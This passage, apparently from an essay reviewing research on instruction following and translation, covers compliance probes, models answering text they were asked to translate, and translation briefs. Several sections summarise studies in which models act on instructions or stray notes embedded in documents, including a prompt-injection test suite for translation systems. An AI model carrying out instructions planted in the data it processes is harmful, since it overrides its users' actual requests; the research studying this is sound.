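Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning can add more than style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports tests of Llama and Mistral models of several sizes on standard benchmarks instead of human preferences. A handful of examples were enough to set the style of the answers, but scores in mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept rising as the training set grew. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar division in a one-billion-parameter model. A little supervised fine-tuning taught the model the form of a worked solution, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results then improved its reasoning.

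Part of this dispute is about words, because the original hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out. Its supporters count an ability as already present if a few examples, a small change to the parameters or a good prompt brings it out. Critics expect an ability that is already present to stop improving after very little training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that after post-training (the stages that follow pre-training), models needed much shorter programs to reach the same strong performance. On that measure, post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach, which is a real change even if the abilities are not new.

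Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, instruction-tuned 90 models and found that their performance on a task correlated significantly with their base models' performance when given examples in the prompt. The choice of tuning tasks also mattered. *SkillEval* (2026) compares 81 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on many separate skills. The tuned versions had somewhat higher estimates on 38 skills and somewhat lower ones on 36, with the clearest gains mostly in following instructions. These comparisons are observational, so they can't isolate the effect of the tuning itself.

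The hypothesis is about where abilities come from, and it is compatible with either answer to the question about meaning. A base model may have learned what requests mean during pre-training, and even very shallow tuning could then lead it to act on them. Kung and Peng likewise concede that the pre-trained model, which they did not study, may already have some understanding of instructions.

### Looking inside for compliance

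One way past this difficulty is to look inside the network for a signal of whether a response does what the instruction asks. Earlier studies had reported a single "instruction-following dimension" in models' internal activity. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, tested how general such a signal is. They used probes (small classifiers that predict some property from a network's activity) to predict whether a response satisfied the request in the prompt.

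The nine tasks included writing a sentence of a given length, avoiding a particular word, producing a valid data format and writing on a set topic. For each of three instruction-tuned models, the researchers trained specialist probes on one task at a time and a general probe on all nine together. These are some of the average accuracies, where 50% would be chance:

| Probe | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
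|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | 84% | 82% | 84% |
| Word count | 73% | 76% | 72% |
| Sentiment | 69% | 71% | 63% |
| Topic | 66% | 69% | 60% |
| General, all nine tasks | 68% | 72% | 63% |

The general probe's peak accuracy was consistently lower than the specialists', as Rocchetti and Ferrara write, but on these averages it beat the topic specialist in all three models. Across all nine tasks, it was four to eight points below the specialists' mean. A better argument for separate mechanisms is that specialist probes usually transferred poorly, except to some related tasks. Probes could also detect success at counting characters in early layers, whereas success at matching a topic or sentiment became clearest in later ones. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models follow instructions by coordinating many linguistic skills, without one general process that checks for compliance.

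A probe can show that a network's activity contains information, but not that the model uses it. The researchers tried removing the information that one probe relied on, but they measured the effect on other probes, not on what the model wrote. The probed models also only read the responses, which had been collected beforehand from four models and from existing texts. The probes may therefore detect whether a given text fits a request, rather than whether a model is keeping track of its own compliance.

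This also matters for their conclusion that models monitor compliance as they write but do not plan for it. They base that conclusion on the accuracy of the probes, which stayed near chance until the response began. But until then the model had read only the prompt, and because someone else had written the response, the model's activity could hardly show whether it would comply. Their accuracy would have been much the same if the models did plan.

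Two further studies suggest caution about probes in general. According to *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a model that can't do a task may not represent the instruction for it either. To account for this, the paper scores separately whether an answer is of the right kind, even if it is wrong. A model that answers "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France has used the instruction but lacks the fact. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe for truth, trained on one type of arithmetic, transferred weakly to factual statements, but almost perfectly once the prompt included an instruction to judge them. Weak transfer may therefore depend on the prompt as well as on how the model works.

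### Instructions that conflict with a habit

Behaviour gives a more direct answer if following the instruction and carrying on as usual lead to different outputs. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tests small models this way on three tasks. The model has to be able to do the ordinary task and also to change its response when told to, and the paper measures how often it gives the standard answer anyway. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated compliance from task success in five models and found that compliance varied with the type, number and position of the constraints in a prompt. That agrees with Rocchetti and Ferrara's view that following instructions isn't a single ability.

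Tests of larger models can create the competing habit within the conversation. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, had a user ask for every question in a conversation to be translated into Russian, for example. They then inserted between 1 and 50 replies, supposedly by the model, that used French, and checked which language it chose next. Other conversations opposed two programming languages, two styles of writing or two attitudes to being helpful. These are the results for some of the thirteen models, averaged over all eight such conflicts and all lengths of conversation:

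| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 4% |
| Hermes-4 70B, with reasoning | 60% |

Reasoning here means text that the model writes to work through a problem before it answers. It produced large gains, and the same model could usually act on the words "into Russian" when it reasoned first. This suggests that many failures without reasoning were not failures to understand those words. But Hermes-4 sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then gave the other one, so interpreting the instruction correctly didn't guarantee that the model would follow it.

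The translation scoring checked only the language of the reply, so a model that answered a question in Russian instead of translating it would have passed. It is also debatable whether following the pattern is always a mistake, since a user who has received twenty replies in French without complaining may be happy with French. Here, though, the user had asked for Russian every time and never withdrew the request.

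Camassa and Shiller found that when an instruction asked the model to repeat a fixed sentence, compliance depended on what the sentence said. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time, on average, when told to state that it loved being helpful or that the earth was round. When the instructed and inserted sentences were swapped, so that it had to say it hated being helpful or that the earth was flat, it complied 6% of the time. This is, in a sense, sensitivity to meaning, but a model that ignored the instruction and always wrote the agreeable or true sentence would produce an even larger gap. The result is therefore clearer evidence of which sentence the model favoured than of whether the instruction influenced it.

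Camassa and Shiller also tested the effects of engaging with the question and of varying the output separately, in three models. Models told to classify each question as science or humanities switched to the inserted pattern about as easily as models told to repeat a fixed phrase, although classification requires reading the question. They kept to their instruction much better when it was to write varied sentences about a fixed topic, for which the question was irrelevant. How long a model keeps to an instruction is therefore a poor guide to how much it takes the user's text into account.

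### From meaning to purpose

Webson and Pavlick considered sensitivity to the meaning of prompts "necessary—but not sufficient" for understanding language. The same holds for understanding what a skill is for. A model that ignores the words "for a four-word display" can't adapt its translation to the display.

But a model may use every word of "Translate the sentence into English" and still ignore what the translation is for, giving the same one to the traveller, the student and the display. The experiments above change what the instruction asks for and check whether the output changes. To test whether a model understands purpose, an experiment has to keep the request the same and change who needs the result, or why.

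## Do models translate when they should answer, or answer when they should translate?

A model has to work out whether a translation is wanted before it can fit one to its reader. If a traveller asks in German how else to get to Ulm, the model might translate the question into English instead of answering it. If an English speaker types "Is there a bus to Ulm?" under a request for a German translation, meaning to show the result to the station staff, the model might instead reply that several companies run buses to Ulm. Neither reply would help, even if it were fluent and accurate.

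### When a trained habit takes over

*Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) describes an extreme case of training on one task displacing another. A model was trained on a form of natural language inference, with "True" or "False" as the answer, and then given a prompt for English-to-German translation that included a worked example. After 500 training steps, more than 99% of its outputs were "True" or "False". These outputs made no sense as inference either, because the prompt didn't contain a claim to assess. According to the paper, training pushed the model strongly towards this format whatever the input was, because all the training examples shared it.

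One can describe such a model as guessing which task a prompt poses. The guess depends on how well the prompt fits each task and on how strongly the model expected that task beforehand:

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) · P(task)

This has the same form as the calculation for the CoinRun agent's goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt fits translation 100 times better than it fits inference. If the two tasks are equally probable before the prompt is considered, the model will translate. If fine-tuning has made inference 10,000 times more probable than translation beforehand, the odds favor inference by 100 to 1, although the prompt is the same and the model may be just as able to translate as before. The network need not perform this calculation. But if the description is right, a trained habit should intrude most on prompts that resemble the training examples, and a sufficiently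 different prompt should still get an appropriate response.

Translation can become a habit of this sort, as it did in the models that learned to write English and then answered in English when asked for German. Training on translation can also make a model less responsive to the rest of a request. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt that asked for Spanish in a formal tone, and the model used the formal word for "your". After fine-tuning on a million Spanish and English sentence pairs, it used the informal one, even though the researchers had mixed in other data to protect its general abilities. Its COMET score rose from 86.0 to 87.0. *Tower+* (2025) reports that specialised translation models did much worse than general-purpose ones on a test that combined translation with further instructions. Translation made up only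 22% of the fine-tuning data for the Tower+ models, and the rest covered mathematics, programming, question answering and other tasks.

In these cases the user wanted a translation, and the model failed to adjust it. Translating a German question that the user wanted answered would be a more basic mistake. Experiments with other narrow tasks suggest that training a model on one task doesn't necessarily cause this mistake.

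### Models that keep following other instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, on one task at a time. One training set paired titles with poems, and another paired chess players' ratings with the moves of a game. They then gave each fine-tuned model a broad range of ordinary requests. A language model compared its responses with those of the same base model after instruction tuning on LIMA's roughly 1,000 examples, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

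| Fine-tuned on | Llama 2 7B win rate | OLMo 7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Mathematics word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on any of the tasks except chess made the models much better at handling unrelated requests. When asked how US states got their names, a model trained only on recipes gave a somewhat coherent answer, though it began with a hyphen, as the ingredient list in every recipe did. The model trained on chess responded with a game of chess.

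In a second experiment that helps explain this, Hewitt and colleagues trained the models on LIMA's responses alone, leaving the instructions blank, so the data didn't show which response belonged to which request. These models won about 43% of the comparisons, so the base models must already have known a good deal about which responses suit which requests. To check this directly, the researchers measured how often a model gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to some other instruction. Base Llama 2 did so in 80.4% of pairs, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned version, at 77.4%. This suggests that base models have some idea of which response fits an instruction but lack a tendency to produce responses at all.

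Very little may be needed to produce that tendency. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted base Llama 2's output with three handwritten rules, without training the model. One rule made the model more likely to stop as its response got longer, another changed the probabilities of 15 words or symbols by fixed amounts, and the third discouraged repetition. The adjusted model's win rate was 24.4%, about the same as after training on mathematics problems. A rule for stopping contains no information about what people want from a recipe or a translation, so any such information reflected in the model's responses had to come from pre-training.

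The figures are still well below 50%, so these models are not good assistants. Hewitt and colleagues also chose how long to train each model by its win rate on a separate set of broad requests, which favours versions that still follow other instructions. Longer training might have made the models perform the narrow task more often when asked for something else.

### How narrow training can do both

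The two sets of results measure different things, although they look contradictory. In the true-or-false experiment, the model could translate from an example in the prompt at first, then lost that ability. Hewitt and colleagues started with base models that hardly responded to instructions, and found that they improved. Narrow training could make a base model more likely to respond to instructions but worse at copying a pattern from its prompt.

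How uniform the training responses are probably matters too. "True" and "False" responses barely vary, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chess was the exception partly because most games open with one of a few moves. A model can do well on such data by starting every response the same way, whatever the prompt. Poems begin in many different ways, so a poetry model has to take the title into account. Translations vary just as much in content, but in a single-direction training set they are all in the same language, and the language was what Zhu and colleagues' models got wrong.

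A model's response also depends on how closely the prompt resembles its training prompts. Hewitt and colleagues found that the model trained on mathematics problems responded to very similar requests in the same style and notation as those problems. It responded to most other requests normally, except that it added a final line with four hash signs and a whole number, which is how the training data marked its answers. This fits the prediction that a habit intrudes most on familiar prompts, and shows that some of the habit can remain in responses that are otherwise appropriate.

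Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such remnants inside the network. They studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including some trained on false facts, some on bad advice and one to love cats. They ran each model and its original on the same random web text and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens. This difference reflected the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. When the researchers amplified the difference while a model was writing, its output became more like its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

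An agent based on GPT-5 identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models when given the results from these traces and up to five exchanges with the model. An agent that could only talk to the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. Minder and colleagues also replaced the relevant part of a model's activity with the corresponding part from the original model. This worsened predictions of the training data in all three models they tried and improved predictions of unrelated text in two. The result supports their view that the trace is a form of overfitting, in which the model processes text as if its training subject were always relevant.

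So a narrowly trained model can be biased towards its training on every input without showing it in most of its responses. Whether the bias shows would depend on how strong it is and how clearly the prompt calls for something else. This would explain both the 99% of "True" and "False" outputs and the recipe model's ability to discuss US states. But this is an extrapolation, because Minder and colleagues did not test translation, and the traces they found mostly concerned subject matter rather than the choice of task.

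Their results also support the *Tower+* approach of mixing tasks. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces substantially, and when there were equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one small model, the added text also made the intended facts harder to teach. Broad training of the kind used to produce chat assistants left little or no trace. A general-purpose assistant is therefore unlikely to translate everything just because its training included some translation. Assistants mostly practise responding to requests, which can cause the opposite error of answering when they should translate.

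### Answering the text instead of translating it

Developers run into this error when they use models to translate instruction-tuning data. Most of the high-quality data is in English, and translating it is cheaper than having experts write more. But every record contains a request, so a model asked to translate "Make this sentence more polite" into Korean has two requests in its prompt and should act only on the request to translate.

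*InstaTrans* (Kim and Park, 2024) compared language models with commercial translation services by having each system translate 30 records from each of four groups in the Alpaca dataset into Korean. GPT-4 then scored the translations for completeness, from 0 if the instruction or the response was missing to 100 if both were there.

| Translator | Correcting text | Rephrasing text | Code | Other | Average |
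|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 83.7 | 69.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.8 | 55.0 | 80.8 | 76.0 | 65.2 |
| Google's translator | 75.0 | 82.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 | 82.2 |
| Papago | 75.5 | 78.0 | 67.5 | 87.8 | 77.2 |

Kim and Park report that the language models often wrote new responses instead of translating the ones in the data, and attribute this to training that teaches models to respond to any instruction. The gap in scores between GPT-4 and the commercial services was widest on requests to rephrase or correct a text, and it disappeared on code. GPT-4's average score of 69.4 doesn't mean that it answered 30.6% of the records instead of translating them. The sample was small, and GPT-4 judged its own output as well as that of the other systems.

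Specialising in translation did not always stop models from answering when they should translate. TowerInstruct, a translation model tuned to follow instructions, scored 32.1 for completeness, while its base model, TowerBase, scored 39.9. On Korean translations of science questions, TowerInstruct's BLEU score was 22.1, against 38.8 for TowerBase. Kim and Park say TowerInstruct often answered without translating. But TowerBase was already poor at these records, so instruction tuning explains only part of the low scores.

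### How often models answer plain questions

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, measured the error with 817 factual questions, translated between English and four other languages. BLEU turned out to be a bad way to detect it. For a question about films that Australia still bans for being offensive, a good rewording scored 23, while the sentence "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive" scored 39, because it shared more of its wording with the reference. The researchers therefore counted how many outputs ended in a question mark. Averaged over all the models they tested in each direction, the results for plain questions were:

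| Other language | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 90.4% | 73.1% |
| French | 92.6% | 73.9% |
| Romanian | 90.8% | 74.6% |
| Russian | 90.3% | 70.8% |

Sun and Miceli-Barone conclude that models are more likely to answer a question instead of translating it if it is in English, probably because a question is more distracting in the language they know best. The comparison isn't quite fair for German, French and Romanian, because two weaker families of models, T5 and FLAN-T5, translated only from English. But the gap is just as large for Russian, on which neither family was tested. A missing question mark may also mean that the model wrote something irrelevant rather than an answer, and models are more likely to do that when they write in a language they know less well.

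Size had different effects in different families:

| Models | Sizes, in parameters | Plain questions, as size increased |
|---|---|---|
| T5 and FLAN-T5 | 61 million to 3 billion | Mostly better |
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT | 350 million to 175 billion | Better, with small exceptions |
| Llama 2, no example in the prompt | 7 to 70 billion | Worse |
| Llama 2, one example in the prompt | 7 to 70 billion | Nearly perfect throughout |
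| Llama 2 chat, no example in the prompt | 7 to 70 billion | Better |

The decline in base Llama 2 is less interesting than it looks, because the model often just repeated the English question when asked to translate from English. This counted as a success since the question mark was still there. One example in the prompt was enough to make it translate. The chat version did worse with an example than without one, perhaps because instruction tuning had interfered with its ability to learn from examples.

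*A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024), a follow-up on the systems in a 2024 translation competition, reports lower rates of answering. The study used GPT-4o mini to classify the outputs. Given plain questions, general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 were classified as translating 92% of the time and answering 6% of the time. The 6% is probably too high, because the classifier also labelled 7% of the output from commercial online translators as answers, although practically all of that output ended in a question mark. The general-purpose models' output ended in a question mark 98% of the time. Their prompts also contained four example translations, which would have made the task clearer than it usually is when someone pastes in a single question.

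The differences between systems grew when the text included a request to answer instead of translate. Language models fine-tuned for translation then kept translating more often than general-purpose ones, and commercial services did so most often. Training for a single task helped here because the system's job was to translate whatever it received.

In February 2026, Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* described users' reports that the AI-based "Advanced" mode of Google Translate sometimes responded to text instead of translating it. This seemed to happen only with certain languages, and switching to the older mode avoided it. Some people who tried to reproduce the behaviour could not, and Google had not commented. Since users were deliberately trying to make the service chat, the reports don't show how often it answers ordinary text. They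 suggest that a language model inside a translation product can still sometimes behave like an assistant, as one would expect from the results of Hewitt and colleagues, who warned developers not to assume that a model tuned for one task would stick to it when the input was unlike the training data.

### Ignorance of purpose, or a lost boundary?

A model that answers "Is there a bus to Ulm?" instead of translating it might not understand that the traveller wants a translation to show the staff. Or it might have failed to separate the request from the text to be translated. These problems need different remedies, so it is worth trying to tell them apart.

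Kim and Park's method split each record into separate lines and passed them to the model as a list, with a prompt that told it not to answer questions or follow instructions in the text. GPT-4's completeness score rose from 69.4 to 87.0, and GPT-3.5's from 65.2 to 82.0. Either change might account for the gain, but neither gave the model the reason anyone wanted the data in Korean. Much of the original problem was therefore in separating the text to translate from the request.

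Larger models aren't necessarily better at separating instructions from the text they are meant to process. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reports that even the best model carried out instructions placed in its data in more than a quarter of cases, and that smaller models in a family tended to do better than larger ones. The paper suggests that the larger ones were more capable of doing both tasks at once. These models are old, but Su, Xu and colleagues found a similar trend in Alibaba's Qwen3 family in *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026). They gave models a document to translate, polish or otherwise process, and hid three harmless notes in it, such as an editor's reminder to revise a paragraph. To pass, a model had to do the task and ignore all three notes. The pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 37.6% for the largest, with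 235 billion. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro generally did better than the open models, but they also acted on some of the notes.

These failures look more like too strong a tendency to find requests in the text than a lack of knowledge about why people have documents translated. It would be strange if the largest Qwen3 had less of that knowledge than the smallest. Su and colleagues think larger models over-interpret the text and treat stray remarks as requests from the user. Letting a model reason before answering made most of the small and medium-sized versions worse, but it helped the three that use a mixture-of-experts design, including the largest. Further training with rewards for ignoring these remarks also helped.

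Models also make the reverse mistake and treat the user's own words as part of the text. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models a pasted passage to edit, followed on the next line by a casual remark from the user. They counted how often the remark's content ended up in the edited passage. In other versions they put markers around the pasted text, either alone or with an instruction to leave out everything outside them.

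| Model | Remark on the next line | With markers | With markers and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 66.7% | 35.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 7.3% | 0.3% |

Markers reduced the error in 19 of the 20 models, but a blank line before the remark did not significantly reduce it in any of them. Most of these errors therefore came from uncertainty about where the text ended.

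But a reader who understands the purpose of a text can often tell where it ends without markers. In one case, the user pasted a technical question and added "I barely slept last night". DeepSeek V4 Pro worked this into the revised question as "After a sleepless night". Strangers who might answer the question don't need to know how the writer slept, so its purpose was enough to show that the remark wasn't part of it. The model either didn't consider that purpose or gave it too little weight. Such mistakes are weaker evidence of this problem when the remark could belong to the text. Most models absorbed a comment about code placed after a program more often than a casual remark, and a careful human editor might well do the same.

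The opposite error can be interpreted in the same two ways. A model that responds "True" to a translation prompt has failed to recognise the task, so its response isn't evidence of whether it knows what translations are for. To show that a model lacks this knowledge, we would need a case where it identified the request and the text correctly and still did something pointless, as a model might when it calls a search tool for a fact it already has.

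Kim and Park's correction records come close to such a case. Suppose a record asks for a correction of "He go to work" and gives the response "He goes to work". Korean verbs don't change in this way, so a faithful translation would make the two sentences identical, and a model would learn nothing from the record about correcting mistakes. Kim and Park argue that such sentences should stay in English. A system that translates everything it is given could wrongly translate them even if it could tell the text from the request.

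GPT-4 also scored how informative the translated records were. On the correction records, the plain GPT-4 translations got 50.8, Google's 51.3 and Papago's 53.3. Kim and Park argue that the language models understood the records better, because their translations' informativeness scores were closer to their completeness scores. But the ratio of informativeness to completeness is a poor measure of understanding, since TowerBase had the highest ratio and some of the worst translations. With Kim and Park's special prompt, GPT-4's score on the correction records rose to 71.8. The prompt told it to keep names and quoted phrases in the original language, so GPT-4 may have followed that rule without working out why a translated mistake would be useless.

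## Does a model translate differently when told who the translation is for?

The notice about the train to Ulm needed a different English version for each use. Skopos theory, a theory of translation that Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer set out in 1984, explains why. Its name comes from a Greek word for purpose, and under it a translation is judged by how well it serves its intended use. On an older view, associated with Eugene Nida, a translation should reproduce the meaning and value of the original. Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, trace this history and argue that research on machine translation has mostly kept to the older view. BLEU and COMET scores, for example, don't depend on who will read a translation.

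Christiane Nord developed the theory further with the idea of a translation brief, a statement of a translation's audience, use and conditions. Clients give briefs to human translators, and anyone can put one in a language model's prompt.

Suppose a clothing company's website has the sentence "Die Jacke hält bis minus zehn Grad warm". Here is how a translator might handle three invented briefs:

| Reader and use | English version | What changes |
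|---|---|---|
| A child with a picture book | This jacket keeps you warm even when it's freezing outside. | Simple words replace the exact figure |
| A court deciding whether the company's claim was true | The jacket keeps [the wearer] warm down to minus ten degrees [Celsius]. | The figure stays, and brackets mark the translator's additions |
| An advertisement for American customers | Stay warm down to 14°F. | The sentence is shorter, addresses the customer and uses a familiar unit |

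Each version would suit the other readers badly. The court couldn't use the child's version, because the case may depend on the figure. A purpose doesn't justify every change, though. "Warm in any weather" might sell more jackets, but the company never claimed that.

If a prompt says only that the reader is six years old, the model has to infer what a six-year-old needs. Doing that well is much better evidence that it understands what the translation is for than following instructions to use simple words and leave out the number. Many experiments describe the reader and give explicit instructions in the same prompt, so a better translation doesn't show which of them the model used.

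### Translating with a brief

Early tests of briefs mostly used one pair of languages and a few passages. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, ran a much larger test. Their main benchmark, BOUQuET, supplied 504 English sentences from conversations, social media, stories, how-to articles and other texts, with notes on the context of each. They had models translate these into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, and checked the results in more than 50 languages with a second benchmark, WMT24++. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and the newer Gemma 4 31B, then repeated the main experiments with Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

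Google's Gemini 3 Flash drafted a brief for each BOUQuET sentence from the notes, and a person revised it. For "I am glad that you agree", the brief described a casual, sarcastic message between two female friends. Without the brief, Gemma 3 27B wrote "Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord", which is formal and leaves the writer's gender open. With the brief, it wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement", which uses the informal "tu" and sounds like a message from a friend.

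Gemini 3 Flash also scored the translations from 0 to 100, once for preserving the meaning and once for "adaptedness", or how well they fitted the brief. It was always given the brief, but not told whether the translating model had been given it too. To check these scores, one native speaker of each language rated 160 translations. The correlation between the speaker's adaptedness scores and Gemini's ranged from 0.82 for French to 0.54 for Khmer (1 would be perfect), so the Khmer results are less certain. Separate scores were useful because the two could differ. The Khmer speaker, for example, gave one translation 100 for meaning but 50 for adaptedness because its tone was too harsh.

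These are the average adaptedness scores for the five languages:

| What the model received | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence, without a brief | 63.9 | 74.2 | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| The sentence and five translations of similar sentences | 66.1 | 77.1 | 83.8 | 88.6 |
| The sentence marked within its paragraph | 63.1 | 71.8 | 80.3 | 88.1 |
| The sentence and a brief | 65.8 | 85.4 | 91.7 | 97.4 |

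For every model except the smallest, the brief helped far more than the examples or the paragraph. Qwen3.5 27B, which is not a Google model, gained 9.7 points from a brief, so it is less likely that Gemini simply favoured the output of another Google model. The comparison with examples is weaker because the researchers chose examples close in meaning to the sentence being translated. A formal sentence and a casual one can be about the same thing, so the examples may not have shown the right style for the audience.

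Briefs mattered most for informal text. Gemma 3 27B gained 16.5 points on conversations but only 2.5 on how-to articles, and its scores for news in the second benchmark hardly changed. Merx and colleagues suggest that models tend to write in the formal style of the prose they learned from, a style that already suits news reports. In the second benchmark, the gains were also larger for Arabic and Japanese (20 to 28 points), which mark social relationships in their grammar, than for French, Italian and Dutch (13 to 16). English usually doesn't show the relationship between two speakers, so a translator into Japanese has to get that information from another source, such as a brief.

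Briefs sometimes made the 4-billion-parameter model's output worse. In Javanese, the share of outputs that failed completely rose from 7.0% without a brief to 45.5% with one. In most of these failures the model wrote in the wrong language, often Indonesian, and in some it answered a question instead of translating it. But when the model did produce a translation, the brief raised its adaptedness by 14.7 points. The researchers then trained this model on translations that the 27-billion-parameter version had written from briefs. Training on Javanese examples cut the Javanese failure rate to 4.0%, and training on Ukrainian examples alone cut it to 7.6%. Ukrainian examples are unlikely to have taught the model what Javanese readers expect, so its main difficulty was probably handling a longer request.

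It is less clear whether adapting a translation makes it less accurate. Gemini scored Gemma 3 27B's French translations for meaning. It scored those written with a brief 2.4 points higher than those written without one when it could see the brief, but 2.3 points lower when it couldn't. The scores for Khmer reversed in a similar way. The adapted translations also scored lower on a version of COMET. Skopos theory predicts some of this disagreement, because a judge who doesn't know about the sarcastic friend will see "finalement" as an unexplained addition. But a judge who does know may also forgive real errors, and the researchers had no human ratings made without the brief to settle the question.

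### Obeying a style instruction or inferring what a reader needs

The briefs in the main experiment usually described the situation and also asked for a style, so the results above combine inference with obedience. Merx and colleagues separated them by giving Gemma 3 27B only one part of the brief at a time. (They call the style directions the "purpose" of the translation, but these were requests such as "Use casual, colloquial language".)

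| Adaptedness | No brief | Situation only | Style directions only | Full brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 89.0 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 98.3 |
| Indonesian | 83.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| Ukrainian | 90.7 | 95.4 | 94.5 | 96.9 |
| Khmer | 72.3 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Javanese | 77.2 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 84.4 |

In French, Indonesian and Ukrainian, describing the situation helped slightly more than asking for the style. So the model can generally work out that a chat between two friends should be translated casually. In Javanese, asking for the style helped more. This may be because the model knows less about how Javanese speakers address different people, which would be a gap in its knowledge of Javanese rather than in its understanding of why readers want translations.

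Another test of inference used CoCoA-MT, a benchmark that scores translations by checking for known formal or informal phrases, without an AI judge. Models had to produce a formal and an informal version of each sentence, so a model that ignored the request would score about 50%. Averaged over eight languages, Gemma 3 27B scored 95.0% when the prompt named the style and 93.1% when it only described a social situation. Only outputs that contain a known phrase can be scored. In one set of situation prompts, 39% of Japanese outputs and 81% of Dutch outputs contained one.

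The 93.1% also depends on a change Merx and colleagues made after seeing their first results. One of their formal situations was originally a public online forum where two people had just met. Gemma's scored translations for the forum were formal 89.8% of the time in Hindi and 72.3% in Japanese, but only 7.4% in German. The researchers replaced the forum with a professional conference, and the formal share was then between 77.5% and 100% in every language. They see the forum result as a sign that the model knows local conventions, because Germans commonly address strangers online with the informal "du".

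This is plausible, but the German figure is weak evidence. Only 10.6% of the scored German translations of these sentences were formal without any instruction, so describing the forum may have had almost no effect. The Japanese result is more convincing, because describing the forum raised the formal share from 36.8% to 72.3%. Even without an instruction, the model used formal German in 78.0% of the scored call-centre sentences, so it must have inferred something about the audience from the sentences themselves.

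Most people who want a translation don't write a brief, so Merx and colleagues tested whether a model could write its own. The model first read the English paragraph, with the sentence to translate marked, and wrote a short description of the setting, audience and tone. It then translated the sentence using that description. This raised Gemma 3 27B's adaptedness by 6.5 points, 71% of the gain from the researchers' brief. For Gemma 4 31B, the figure was 80%.

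Yet Gemma 3 27B's score had fallen by 2.3 points when it translated the sentence directly from the marked paragraph. This was partly because of the format. When the model translated all the paragraph's sentences as a numbered list, its score rose, but by only 0.3 points. The model could evidently infer a good deal about the audience from the paragraph, but it made little use of this unless it had to describe the audience first. Gemma 4 31B's written reasoning suggests why. According to Merx and colleagues, that model tended to draft a translation immediately, then deliberate over individual words without considering who would read them.

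Writing a brief can also lose information. In another test, the translation needed grammatical forms that matched a person's gender, and the only clue to that gender was in the preceding sentence. Gemma 3 27B was correct 67.5% of the time when it received both sentences, but 60.7% when it translated from its own brief. The brief was meant to cover setting, audience and tone, and may have left out the person's gender.

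### Do people prefer the results?

Kayano and Sugawara tested briefs, which they call specifications, on documents that companies really do translate. They took statements of corporate philosophy from the annual reports of 33 listed Japanese companies, one from each industry on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. GPT-4o, through ChatGPT, translated them into English with a minimal prompt and with a specification of the context, the purpose, the readers and the tone. The purpose was to appeal to investors around the world. In another version, ChatGPT used the specification to revise the output of Google Translate. Two professional evaluators then marked the errors in each version:

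| Weighted errors (lower is better) | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 1.82 | 2.29 |
| ChatGPT, minimal prompt | 1.04 | 1.28 |
| ChatGPT with specification | 0.70 | 1.29 |
| ChatGPT revising Google Translate with specification | 0.38 | 1.03 |

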